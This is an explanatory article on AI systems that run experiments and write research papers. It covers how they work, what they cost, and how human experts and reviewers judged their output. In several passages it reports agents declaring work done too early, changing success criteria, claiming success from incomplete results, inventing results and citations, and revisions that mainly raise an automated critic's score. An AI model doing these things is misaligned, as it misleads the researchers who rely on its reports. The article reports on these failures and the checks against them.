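# AI systems that conduct research and write their own papers

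## What an automated research system is

An automated research system is software that uses AI to do some or all of the steps of scientific research, from finding a question to running the experiments and writing up the result. The most complete systems take a topic and return a finished paper. Most of them do research on AI itself, where experiments can run entirely on computers.

FARS (Fully Automated Research System), built by the developer Analemma, is a recent example. Analemma gave it nine topics, including memory in AI agents and continual learning, and ran it for 417 hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) gives the starting date as 12 February 2026. The system produced 166 papers without human intervention, 94 of which fell outside the nine topics. One paper reports a negative result, that a plausible explanation for the success of a certain language-model technique was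 not sufficient. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, put the cost at about $1,120 a paper. The system produced a paper every two and a half hours on average, but it ran many projects in parallel, and a single one could take much longer.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

An automated research system is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. By itself, a model can only reply. An agent is a model that is connected to tools, such as a literature search and a computer that runs code, and run in a loop so that it receives the result of each step before it takes the next. This lets it carry out a long task without help.

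The scaffold, which some developers call a harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, instructions and memory, and it checks the model's output. It also compensates for some of the model's weaknesses. Tang and colleagues note that a model given a whole study tends to rush through it in one pass and mark it complete too early, so the FARS scaffold breaks each study into small items and gives them to the model one at a time. A finding that "AI cannot do this" therefore applies to one model in one scaffold, and either can change, as Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

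An end-to-end research system goes from a topic or question to a finished paper without a person doing any of the steps. Many systems do less. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of the field, includes any agent that completes at least one stage of research while choosing its own next action, so a program that only proposes hypotheses counts. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the popular label "AI scientist" for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise them based on the results. King does not think that writing a paper is enough to make a language model an AI scientist. The AI Scientist is also the name of a specific system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, which Yamada, Lange et al. (2026) describe in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*.

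A paper's artifacts are the plans, code, logs and raw outputs behind it. FARS saved all of these to a public repository as it worked. Readers need them because they can't tell from the manuscript alone whether a number in a table came from a real run.

### Four questions behind the word "autonomous"

Developers often call their systems autonomous, but the word covers at least four things: who chose the question, who did the work, who selected which outputs to show, and who checked them. The answers can differ within a single project, so scales that give autonomy one number produce odd results. Ding and colleagues place The AI Scientist at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, since its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, places it at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, since people still decide whether to accept what it produces. Both placements are reasonable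 because the scales measure different things. Readers also disagree when they use the same scale. When a second reader coded ten of the works in the survey by Ding and colleagues, the two readers gave the same autonomy level only half the time, although the second reader had only the abstracts.

A person nearly always helps choose the question. Of the 24 working systems in that survey, 21 have at least one point where a person supplies something, such as a topic, starting code or an approval. Analemma's team gave FARS its nine topics and a fixed computing budget, and required it to study AI through experiments that didn't need human annotators. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) distinguishes decisions about how to reach a goal that people have set from decisions about which research to pursue. It cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By the company's own count,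 Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, but it doesn't work fully autonomously in any part the company has measured.

The developers' selection of results is easier to overlook. In 2025 the team behind The AI Scientist entered three of its papers in a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The team gave the system the workshop's theme and picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, but did not change the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue that the same papers would have emerged without the filtering, only among many others and at a greater total cost. That is true, but a reader who sees only three papers learns little about how many worse ones the system would have produced along the way. For a third of the systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, the developers do not disclose how they selected the results. FARS is useful here because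 its developers put every paper online, including the weak ones.

Checking can mean a colleague's quick read, a formal review, another AI model's opinion or a mechanical test, and these differ greatly in strength. Mathematics has the strongest kind. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude proved a weaker result about the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and Lean, a proof assistant that checks every logical step of a proof written as code, confirmed it.

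| Kind of system | Who chose the question? | Who did the work? | Who selected what to show? | Who checked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, all output released (FARS, 2026) | People gave nine topics; the system formed the hypotheses and often left the topics | The system | Nobody; all 166 papers went online | Automatic checks during the run, then volunteer reviewers for 140 of the papers |
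| End-to-end system, filtered output (The AI Scientist at the 2025 workshop) | People gave a theme; the system formed the ideas | The system | Its developers, at each stage | Its developers, who inspected the code, then the workshop's reviewers |
| Agents on one mathematical problem (Anthropic's August 2026 result) | A staff member named the problem; the model ended up proving something else | The model, with people condensing the proof | The model chose among its own ideas; Anthropic announced the result | Mathematicians and Lean |

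None of these answers measures how good the research is. King makes this point about his own six-level scale: a system with little autonomy may make an important discovery, and a fully autonomous one may produce trivial or wrong work.

### How a paper becomes accepted science

Researchers often first release a paper as a preprint on an open server such as arXiv, where moderators may screen it but nobody referees it. Analemma's team uploaded only a small subset of the FARS papers to arXiv, after people had checked the facts and citations and compared the text with the artifacts. These checks did not change the system's ideas, experiments or results.

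To get a paper peer-reviewed, an author submits it to a journal or, more often in computer science, to a conference. An editor (at a conference, an area chair) typically sends it to two or three other researchers in the field. According to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026), graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of this reviewing, nearly always without pay. AAAI, an AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026 and needed a committee of 28,000 people to handle them. To keep the process fair, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, treats it as a conflict of interest if a reviewer is the author's relative, doctoral adviser or co-author from the past three years.

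Reviewers usually score a paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, give an overall rating, and list strengths and weaknesses. The area chair weighs the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper. Both judge the work mainly from the manuscript. Authors may supply code, but reviewers rarely have time to rerun the experiments.

"Accepted at a top conference" can describe very different achievements, because some venues are harder to get into than others. The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, just under a quarter, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR's main conference accepted 32% that year. Workshops, which are smaller side events on one theme, are easier to get into. The ICLR workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's papers, and would probably have accepted one of them,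 had a 70% acceptance rate. NeurIPS (2026) announced 102 workshops for its 2026 conference, and it typically lets each one advertise its own call for papers.

Reviewers also often disagree. Tang and colleagues recall that in 2021 NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached opposite verdicts on 23% of them. Yamada and colleagues' figures for the same experiment imply that one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers miss most mistakes, too. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is right, and even weaker evidence that the system that produced it is reliable.

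Human science can tolerate such unreliable peer review partly because it has other checks. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, publication systems rest on the assumption that the author has already checked the work and takes responsibility for it, so reviewers are taking a second look. An end-to-end system can submit a paper that no person has looked at.

### Automated discovery before 2025

Attempts to automate discovery are nearly as old as AI, and King traces them to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s. It worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings by searching through candidate structures with rules that chemists had supplied. A successor, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples. BACON, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed, looked for laws in tables of numbers by trying ratios and products until one stayed constant.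 Given the planets' distances from the sun and the lengths of their years, it could arrive at Kepler's third law, that the cube of the distance divided by the square of the year is the same for every planet. But it was rediscovering known laws from measurements that people had chosen. Douglas Lenat's programs AM (1977) and EURISKO (1983) looked for new concepts and conjectures instead. King still considers it an unresolved problem how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not build in.

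These programs mostly worked on existing data. Adam, a "robot scientist" that King and his colleagues described in papers of 2004 and 2009, could produce its own. It studied what particular genes do in baker's yeast. It represented competing hypotheses as logical statements, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and updated each hypothesis's probability based on the results. King, who led the project and is therefore not a neutral judge, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Its scope was narrow. People had engineered the model of the organism, the laboratory tests, the range of possible hypotheses and the hardware in advance, as Gusev and Bernal Neira note, and people wrote the papers.

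SCIgen wrote papers but did no research. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it in 2005 to embarrass conferences with low standards. It filled sentence templates with random computer-science jargon and added graphs and citations. A conference accepted one of its papers, "Rooter", that year without review. Other people then used the program to pad their publication records, and Springer and IEEE later withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé reported finding 243 SCIgen papers in the published literature. Any attentive expert could see that the text was nonsense, so its publication is stronger evidence of carelessness at some venues than of skill in machine writing.

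The AI Scientist, first described in a preprint in August 2024, combined doing research with writing papers. The system proposed an idea in machine learning, wrote and ran the code, drafted a paper about the outcome and reviewed the draft. Unlike SCIgen's papers, its papers referred to experiments that had actually been run. Each project had to start from a template, a small working program written by a person, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. The ideas were mostly variations on what the template already did, and for this reason King judges the resulting insights "largely incremental". The system also invented citations, made mistakes in carrying out its own ideas and could do nothing outside a computer. By 2025 its developers had a version that wrote its own starting code.

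## How the systems turn a research question into a paper

End-to-end research systems go through roughly the same stages as a human researcher. They find an idea, plan and run experiments, write up the results and criticize the draft. They differ in where they start and in how tightly the scaffold controls each stage. The AI Scientist starts from a research area or a workshop's theme, and FARS started from its nine topics. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google Cloud AI Research that starts from the problem and code of a published machine-learning paper and tries to beat its method. All three produce a manuscript and the code behind it.

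Suppose such a system has an idea about image classifiers, programs that learn from examples to label pictures. A classifier might train faster if, halfway through, the training data no longer included the pictures it already labels correctly. The hypothesis is that this cuts training time by a third without making the classifier less accurate.

### From a topic to a hypothesis

The AI Scientist collects its hypotheses in a growing archive. In each round, a language model reads the archive and proposes a batch of variations and extensions. Yamada and colleagues took this approach from algorithms that keep a diverse collection of solutions instead of a single best one. In the template-based version, each entry contains a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own ratings of the idea, from 1 to 10, for interest, novelty and feasibility.

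The system then checks the idea against earlier work in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. It searches for up to ten rounds, adjusting its terms as it goes, and discards the idea if it is too similar to an existing paper. People have studied for years which training examples a model can skip, so a good search might well end the classifier project here, but a search with the wrong terms would let it continue. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite tests from 2026 in which automated novelty checks missed earlier work that was scattered over several papers or absent from the index.

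ScientistTwo looks for ideas in the weaknesses of an existing method. One agent lists the method's limitations, and a second judges whether the list is complete enough to guide an improvement. If it isn't, the first agent extends it. For an image classifier, one limitation might be that it spends most of its training time on pictures it already labels correctly, which suggests skipping those pictures. The system generates several ideas, scores each for novelty and tries the most novel first. Starting from a known weakness gives every idea a clear purpose but keeps the ideas close to the original method. Nam and colleagues say future versions should go beyond "local algorithmic refinements".

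FARS divides the work among four agents. A lead agent searches papers and public code and writes the proposal, a second summarizes what it finds, a third argues against weak directions early on, and a fourth accepts the proposal, rejects it or sends it back for revision. Each proposal must contain a single hypothesis and state what would count as success. After repeated failures, the best draft so far goes ahead anyway, a rule Tang and colleagues call a circuit breaker. This prevents an endless loop, but a FARS paper can therefore start from a proposal that the fourth agent never accepted.

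The wording of the human instructions matters a great deal when the system chooses a research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent a long set of instructions and revised them over 13 development runs. In one run with the field set to computer science, 7 of the 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The agent seems to have drawn these topics from the limits that the instructions placed on its own computer use. After Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidates were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this was not a controlled test. A long list of ideas can also be less varied than it looks. In five later runs, the agent could not see its earlier work, yet it listed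 the same satellite dataset every time and used it in four of the five papers.

### Plans and experiments

FARS turns an accepted proposal into a plan that a program can read. The planning agent looks at how related papers set up their experiments, then writes a list of items in five categories: setting up the software, running the baselines (existing methods for comparison), testing the new method, deciding whether the evidence justifies going on, and analyzing the result in more depth. Each item has its own ordered steps. For the classifier, the baseline would be ordinary training, the main experiment would skip the easy pictures, and the analysis might vary the point at which skipping begins.

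A program checks the plan's format, required fields, category names and order, and sends a faulty plan back with an explanation. These checks would catch a plan that put the analysis before the main experiment, but not one that used an unfair baseline.

Handing over these items one at a time prevents rushed work and keeps the experiment agent to the plan. Tang and colleagues warn that an agent that both runs the experiments and reports on them may add experiments nobody asked for, change the criteria for success or claim success from incomplete results. Before each item, a separate agent compares the intended procedure with the proposal. Afterward, the experiment agent assesses its own work and a program checks that the expected outputs exist. If the new method fails, the system can skip the deeper analysis and write up the negative result. To spare the agent routine problems, FARS provides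 preinstalled software that the agent can't alter, reference files on 19 areas of machine-learning practice, and a cluster of 160 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. It also saves every finished item, so a crash doesn't destroy days of work.

The AI Scientist works with a looser plan and explores many versions of an experiment in a branching tree. Its search has four stages. The system first gets a basic version of the code to run. It then tunes the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each learning step, until training is stable and the code works on at least two datasets. In the third stage, it carries out the research plan. In the fourth, it runs ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to find out what that part contributes. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out. After each stage, a language model picks the most promising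 version, and the next stage starts from it.

Each point in the tree holds one attempt. The model writes a short plan and the code for it, and the system runs the code for at most an hour. If the code crashes, the system marks the attempt as "buggy". If it runs, the system plots the results, and a model that can read images inspects the plots. A missing label or a misleading axis also makes the attempt buggy. In the next round, the system selects several attempts, repairing any that are buggy and improving any that work, and runs the new versions in parallel. It also repeats experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random parts of a training run, to measure how much the results vary by chance.

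A program that runs may still test the wrong thing. In the classifier project, a bug might make the code skip the pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the plots would still look normal. The AI Scientist has another model comment on each script, which may catch such a bug, but Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

ScientistTwo saves money by testing ideas on a small part of a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, before using all of it. One coding agent reproduces the published method on this subset, another tries the new idea, and a critic compares the results. The critic drops ideas that do much worse, moves those that consistently do better on to the full benchmark, and sends promising but unfinished ones back for a limited number of adjustments. This screening can reject a good idea too early. For example,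 training an image classifier without the easy pictures could work with a million pictures but fail on a subset of a few thousand, because too few might remain for it to learn from.

In later rounds, the system uses the logs of successes and failures to produce new ideas, and adds some of its original ideas that it hasn't tried yet. The search stops when the system has enough successes or reaches a limit. If nothing has beaten the published method by then, the system writes no paper. Otherwise, it selects the best idea and runs ablation studies on it. If some part of the method is useless, the system changes the method, and keeps the change only if the results improve. ScientistTwo produced papers for 86 of 107 problems. Picking the winner from several noisy results tends to exaggerate its advantage, because the winner was probably helped by luck. FARS avoids some of this bias by writing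 up failed hypotheses.

### Writing up the results

FARS decides what the paper may claim before it drafts any text. One agent reads the proposal, plan, results and related work and writes a blueprint that links each central claim to the experiments, files, figures and earlier papers that support it. A second agent then drafts the manuscript section by section from the blueprint. In the classifier paper, the blueprint would link the claim that training takes a third less time to a timing log. A claim that the method works for every kind of classifier should not appear in the paper, because there would be no evidence to link it to.

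The system then corrects formatting errors, checks references and figures, compares the numbers in the text with the saved results, and looks for overstated claims. Comparing the numbers doesn't catch errors in the original measurement. If the timer in the classifier experiment left out the time needed to decide which pictures to skip, the numbers in the paper would match the log, but the claim would still be wrong. Human reviewers found some invented results and citations in FARS papers despite these checks.

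The AI Scientist fills in a blank conference template using the notes and plots from its experiments. It runs 20 rounds of literature search and, for each paper it might cite, writes down a reason that guides how the text uses it. A model that reads images checks whether the captions fit the figures. Citation errors still persist, and Yamada and colleagues report that some figures appear in both the main text and the appendix. After ScientistTwo drafts a paper, a model with web access looks up every reference, and a coding agent compares the description of the method with the code. The writing agent then corrects the paper accordingly.

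### Critics inside the system

Nam and colleagues summarize the stages of ScientistTwo in one short piece of code. In plain steps, it works like this:

1. An agent produces a candidate, such as an idea, a set of results or a manuscript.
2. A critic agent examines the candidate and returns a verdict with feedback.
3. If the verdict is "accept", the candidate moves on to the next stage.
4. If the verdict is "refine", another agent revises the candidate using the feedback, and the critic examines the new version.
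5. If the verdict is "reject", or a fixed number of rounds has passed without an acceptance, the system discards the candidate.

The final stages are more lenient than this summary suggests. The critic in these stages is ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer that scores the manuscript from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, one agent plans extra experiments to answer the criticisms, another runs them, and a third revises the text. A further agent acts as an area chair and can ask for changes to the underlying method. When the revision rounds run out, the system releases the best version it has, which may still score below 8.

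This process can improve a paper. A critic might point out that the classifier paper needs a comparison with skipping the same number of pictures at random. If random skipping made the classifier less accurate, the case for skipping the easy pictures would be stronger. The timing error is harder to catch. The model that wrote the experiment left out the time spent choosing pictures, and a critic built on the same model, or on one trained on similar data, may well miss the omission.

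Adding critics of the same kind brings limited benefit because they tend to make the same errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine model judges made the same errors so often that they were equivalent to about two independent judges. If the errors of every pair of judges have a correlation of *r*, then *n* judges are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, by a standard formula. Nine judges are equivalent to two when *r* is about 0.44, and at that correlation, adding more judges would never bring the total above 2.3. The AI Scientist's reviewer combines five reviews of each paper, but the same model writes all five. Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite evidence that models favor their own outputs.

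Another problem with repeated revision is that it favors whatever raises the critic's score. Nam and colleagues measured this on 49 problems, using a second automated reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, that was not used in the revisions. ScholarPeer's average score rose from 5.2 for the first drafts to 6.9 after one round of review and 7.6 after two. The outside reviewer's average went from 5.6 to 5.8 and then to 5.7. The share of papers it would accept rose from 49% to 73.5% after the first round, then fell to 69.4% after the second. The first round therefore seems to have improved the papers somewhat, while the second mostly just raised ScholarPeer's scores. The test is imperfect because the outside reviewer is also an AI system and may share some of the same blind spots.

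One remedy is to use a different model as the critic and give it the records as well as the paper. Fujimura did both. The research agent and an early critic were different OpenAI models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the finished draft. The early critic never changed which question the agent chose, but in all five evaluation runs it changed what the study measured or compared. Claude reran each study, reproduced the numbers in every draft, and found mainly errors of interpretation. In one study, scrambled data had produced effects as large as the real data did, but the abstract presented the effect without mentioning this. The agent rewrote the paper to say that the effect was not established. With only five runs and no comparison group, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from access to the records.

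### What a paper costs

The published costs range from about $9 to almost $4,000, but they don't measure the same thing.

| System | Date | Reported cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | August 2024 | About $15 per paper | Mostly charges for using language models to write code and text |
| FARS | February 2026 | About $1,120 per paper | Model use and GPU fees for the whole run, divided by 166 papers |
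| ResearchArena | 2026 | About $9 per paper | A total of about $1,000 for three agents, divided by 117 papers |
| ScientistTwo | 2026 | $3,765 per problem | Model use and rented virtual machines, averaged over 33 problems |

The $15 in *The AI Scientist* (2024) paid for small projects, in which the system only modified its templates and ran at most five experiments per idea. FARS used around 130 million tokens per paper, a token being a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes, and it had a large GPU cluster for its experiments. The newer systems cost more because they attempt much more, not because automated research has become less efficient. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

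The lowest cost per paper comes from ResearchArena, a deliberately simple setup described in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave three commercial coding agents short guidelines for each stage and let them choose their own ideas within 13 areas of computer science. They estimate that each paper cost roughly a hundredth as much as one from FARS, based on an earlier FARS total of $104,000. But ResearchArena's main experiments ran on a single GPU, so the gap reflects differences in computing as well as in the complexity of the scaffold.

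The average cost per paper also depends on whether failed projects are counted. The FARS figure is the total spent during the run divided by the number of finished papers. Nam and colleagues average over 33 problems from NeurIPS papers. ScientistTwo produced papers for 33 of the 38 NeurIPS problems, so their average probably leaves out the five failures. If the failed attempts cost as much as the others, each finished paper cost about $4,300.

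Prices also depend on how users pay. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent $800 a month on subscriptions for their own agents, and estimate that four weeks of the same use would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use rates. Fujimura recorded a charge of only about $2 per run, for the early critic, because the research agent ran on a subscription. The subscription's usage limits caused delays, and in one run the agent waited over six hours for them to reset. The totals for FARS and ScientistTwo also leave out the time people spend checking the papers afterward.

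### The dispute over elaborate scaffolds

Developers built many of these stages and checks to make up for the weaknesses of older models. People disagree about whether newer models still need them.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides the most careful evidence against elaborate scaffolds. It compares four published scaffolds with a single session of a plain coding agent, which could read and write files, run commands and submit answers. Whenever the agent stopped, a brief message prompted it to continue. Every system had the same models, hardware and time limit. With a leading model, none of the scaffolds beat the plain agent on 30 tasks from MLE-bench, which scores agents on machine-learning competitions, or on 40 tasks from a benchmark of scientific research problems. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, one scaffold did better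 on average, although the difference may be due to chance.

Brilliantov and colleagues also tested the usual components of a scaffold one by one. Letting the model run and debug its own code made by far the largest difference. The choice among four ways of searching through possible solutions made no significant difference. Adding agents could lower performance. On 14 tasks, the single agent's submissions reached medal level 56% of the time, compared with 33% for three agents working in parallel and messaging each other. Based on the run records, a strong agent appears to already do much of what the scaffolds force it to do, including trying unusual approaches, refining the promising ones and reusing earlier work.

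*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks from across the research process. With the leading model it tested, Claude Opus 4.7, a minimal scaffold outperformed ones with many features. With a weaker model, MiniMax-M2.7, success rates stayed between 56% and 58% whichever scaffold it used. These results fit the view that elaborate scaffolds hold strong models back, but give little support to the idea that they help weak ones. After building several generations of research tools, Gusev and Bernal Neira also concluded that, for strong models, the added structure was "mostly in the way". However, they didn't compare the old tools directly with the simpler method, and the models were improving throughout.

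Evidence also suggests that the right scaffold helps. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment on software-repair tasks in which better tools raised an agent's score by 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6. Changing only the model's standing instructions, which people find the easiest part to add, lowered the score by 2.3 points. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents on choosing training data, and the same model produced only plans with a weak scaffold but working procedures with a strong one. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that experts rejected both papers from one agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, while reviewers rated papers from ScientistTwo, which uses the same model for its coding and experiments, about as highly as accepted human papers. The tasks were different, so this comparison is only suggestive.

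Some of this disagreement comes from testing different things. In a machine-learning competition, every attempt gets a score, and a capable agent can use the scores to direct its own search. There is no such score for whether a hypothesis is worth testing or a comparison is fair, so the results of Brilliantov and colleagues may not carry over to open-ended research. Benchmark scores also don't measure some of the most useful parts of FARS, such as saved logs and links from claims to evidence. These let other people check what the agent did, though they may not make it any better at research.

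A heavy scaffold can also make an agent look more independent than it is. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* notes that an open task tests whether an agent can find a method, while a heavily scaffolded one tests whether it can carry out and adapt a method people supplied. It recommends reporting results at several levels of support, from an open instruction to a fully scripted process.

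Models might eventually design their own scaffolds. In the software-repair experiment, an automatic process improved the scaffold by making changes based on records of the agent's runs. The same approach has worked less well for open-ended research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their pilot experiments and asked it to fix the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules around without solving the main problems, repeating mistakes the researchers had already seen in the agents' research.

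## What experts say of the papers

Human experts have judged papers from automated research systems in at least five evaluations. Two used ordinary peer review. A workshop assessed three papers from The AI Scientist, and a conference accepted one from Zochi, a system from the company Intology. In the other three, the researchers running the evaluation recruited the judges themselves. Each result applies to the models used at the time, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones.

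| Evaluation | Models behind the papers | Papers the experts saw | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, ICLR workshop, early 2025 | Models available by early 2025 | Three that the developers picked | Workshop reviewers, who didn't know which papers came from AI |
| Zochi, ACL conference, 2025 | Models available by 2025 | The accepted paper | Conference reviewers |
| FARS, spring 2026 | Models available by February 2026 | 140 of the 166 papers | 55 volunteers, who knew the papers came from AI |
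| Shadow evaluations, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Both papers from the main runs | Researchers who had written their own papers on the same questions |
| ScientistTwo, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33 papers from successful projects | Nine experienced reviewers |

### Two acceptances in 2025

The AI Scientist's papers were reviewed by "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on the limits of deep learning that welcomes ideas that failed. Its organizers and the leadership of ICLR agreed to the experiment beforehand. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. Yamada and colleagues chose the three papers for their fit with the theme, their formatting, and code that ran without errors and implemented the idea.

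Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 means "accept". This put it in the top 45% of the workshop's submissions. It describes a failed attempt to help neural networks cope with new combinations of familiar parts by changing how they are trained. The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold.

The developers withdrew the paper, as they had promised in advance to do with any paper that did well, so the organizers skipped their usual final assessment. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organizers could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage. Strictly speaking, it was never accepted, although it satisfied its reviewers.

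Having one of three papers accepted isn't impressive at a workshop that accepts 70% of its submissions, but three is a very small sample. A team whose papers each had a 70% chance would get at most one accepted about one time in five. The developers' own verdict is more informative, because they have every reason to be generous to their own system. They reviewed all three papers as if for ICLR's main conference and would have accepted none of them. Among other mistakes, they found that one paper credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network from 1997, to the wrong researcher.

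Zochi met a higher standard when ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted its paper for the main proceedings in 2025. But people did part of the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes their role in the text as limited to preparing the manuscript, while a table in the same paper adds internal review and the rebuttal, which is the written reply to reviewers. A good rebuttal can change a reviewer's mind, so their help may have contributed to the acceptance. The acceptance shows that a system can do much of the work behind a main-conference paper, but it doesn't show whether a system could get one accepted without human help.

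Acceptance can also depend on a venue's aims. Sakana AI describes another group that submitted partly AI-written manuscripts to a track for very short papers at ICLR 2025. On average the reviewers recommended rejection, but the track aims to be inclusive and accepted the papers. Sakana AI was comparing the group's work with its own, so it had an interest in pointing this out.

### What reviewers thought of the FARS papers

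The FARS evaluation is the most informative about a system's typical output, because nobody picked out the best papers first. Analemma advertised for volunteer reviewers on social media, received 583 applications and selected 88 people, most of them doctoral students. Of these, 72 had already reviewed more than 20 papers. In the end, 55 people submitted 282 usable reviews. They chose papers in their own fields, with at most three reviewers per paper, and could check the manuscripts against the code and logs.

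Tang and colleagues used ICLR's rating scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. They gave reviewers more lenient instructions than a conference would, telling them not to mark a paper down for being short and to treat a careful experiment that refuted its hypothesis as a full contribution.

The average rating was only 3.17, and the median was 2. About half of the ratings were 0 or 2, 18% were 6, and none were 8 or 10.

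Of the 95 papers with two or more reviews, only two averaged 6. Another 14 papers averaged 6 but had a single reviewer. This is a strict test, because none of these papers was rated above 6, so a paper needed a 6 from every reviewer. At least three other papers received two 6s and a 4, and a real area chair might accept some papers like that. But the two papers that passed may have been lucky. Reviewers gave a 6 in 36 of the 237 reviews of the 95 papers. If they had given 6s at random at that rate, we would expect about one paper to get a 6 from every reviewer.

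The main problem was the experiments, which drew criticism in 93% of the reviews, including every review that gave a 6. The two most common complaints, each made in 47% of reviews, were that a paper used too few datasets or covered too narrow a domain, and that its results might not hold in other settings. Many papers also lacked ablation studies or compared the new method with weak alternatives. Some of these problems arose because Analemma had set FARS up to write short papers, but Tang and colleagues concede that some papers failed to support even their one central claim.

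Reviewers praised the choice of problem as well motivated in 48% of the reviews, but praised a paper's novelty in only 32%. The overall rating correlated much more strongly with the score for contribution (0.74) than with the score for presentation (0.45), so better writing alone would probably not have rescued many papers. One of the better-liked papers tested a single change to a method for compressing language models. It reported both a small gain in accuracy and a decline in the compressed model's ability to predict text.

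The evaluation has several weaknesses. Reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher or more curious. Two of the named reviewers also co-wrote the FARS paper. In 74% of the reviews, the reviewer disclosed using a language model, mostly for polishing and summarizing. The biggest weakness is that the panel reviewed only FARS papers, so we don't know what average score it would have given to ordinary human submissions under the same rules.

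### How many rejections stand behind one acceptance

The FARS results allow an estimate of how informative a single acceptance is. If each paper from a system independently has a probability *p* of acceptance, and the developers submit *n* papers, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 2/95, or about 2.1%, and *n* = 33, this chance is 50%.

A system as weak as FARS would have an even chance of getting at least one paper accepted after 33 submissions. At the FARS run's cost per paper, 33 papers would cost about $37,000, which is not much for a company that wants an announcement. The table compares such a system with one whose papers are accepted 25% of the time, roughly the acceptance rate for all submissions to NeurIPS in 2025.

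| Papers submitted | Chance of at least one acceptance if 2.1% pass | Chance if 25% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% |
| 3 | 6% | 58% |
| 10 | 19% | 94% |
| 33 | 50% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 88% | Over 99% |

If a developer submits one paper and a conference accepts it, the acceptance is evidence favoring the stronger system by about 12 to 1. If the developer submitted 33 papers and reports that at least one got in, the evidence favors the stronger system by only 2 to 1. Readers can therefore learn little from an acceptance without knowing how many papers were submitted. The same problem arises when 33 teams submit one paper each and only the successful team announces its result, even if every team is honest about its own numbers.

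The figure of 33 is rough. Two passes in 95 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 7.4%, so the number of submissions needed for an even chance could be anywhere from 9 to 270. The calculation also treats volunteers' ratings as if they were conference decisions. Developers who can recognize their system's best papers would need fewer submissions, and fewer still at a workshop that accepts 70% of papers.

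This problem affects the two acceptances from 2025 differently. The AI Scientist's developers submitted three papers and tried only one venue, but they had already filtered the output by hand. We can't tell from Zochi's acceptance how many of its other papers failed. Developers could largely fix the problem by reporting how many papers the system produced, how many they submitted and how they chose them.

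### Shadow evaluations

A shadow evaluation avoids the problem by fixing the question and the number of papers in advance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* introduced the method, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so an agent could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The agent received the central question of each paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper later graded the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

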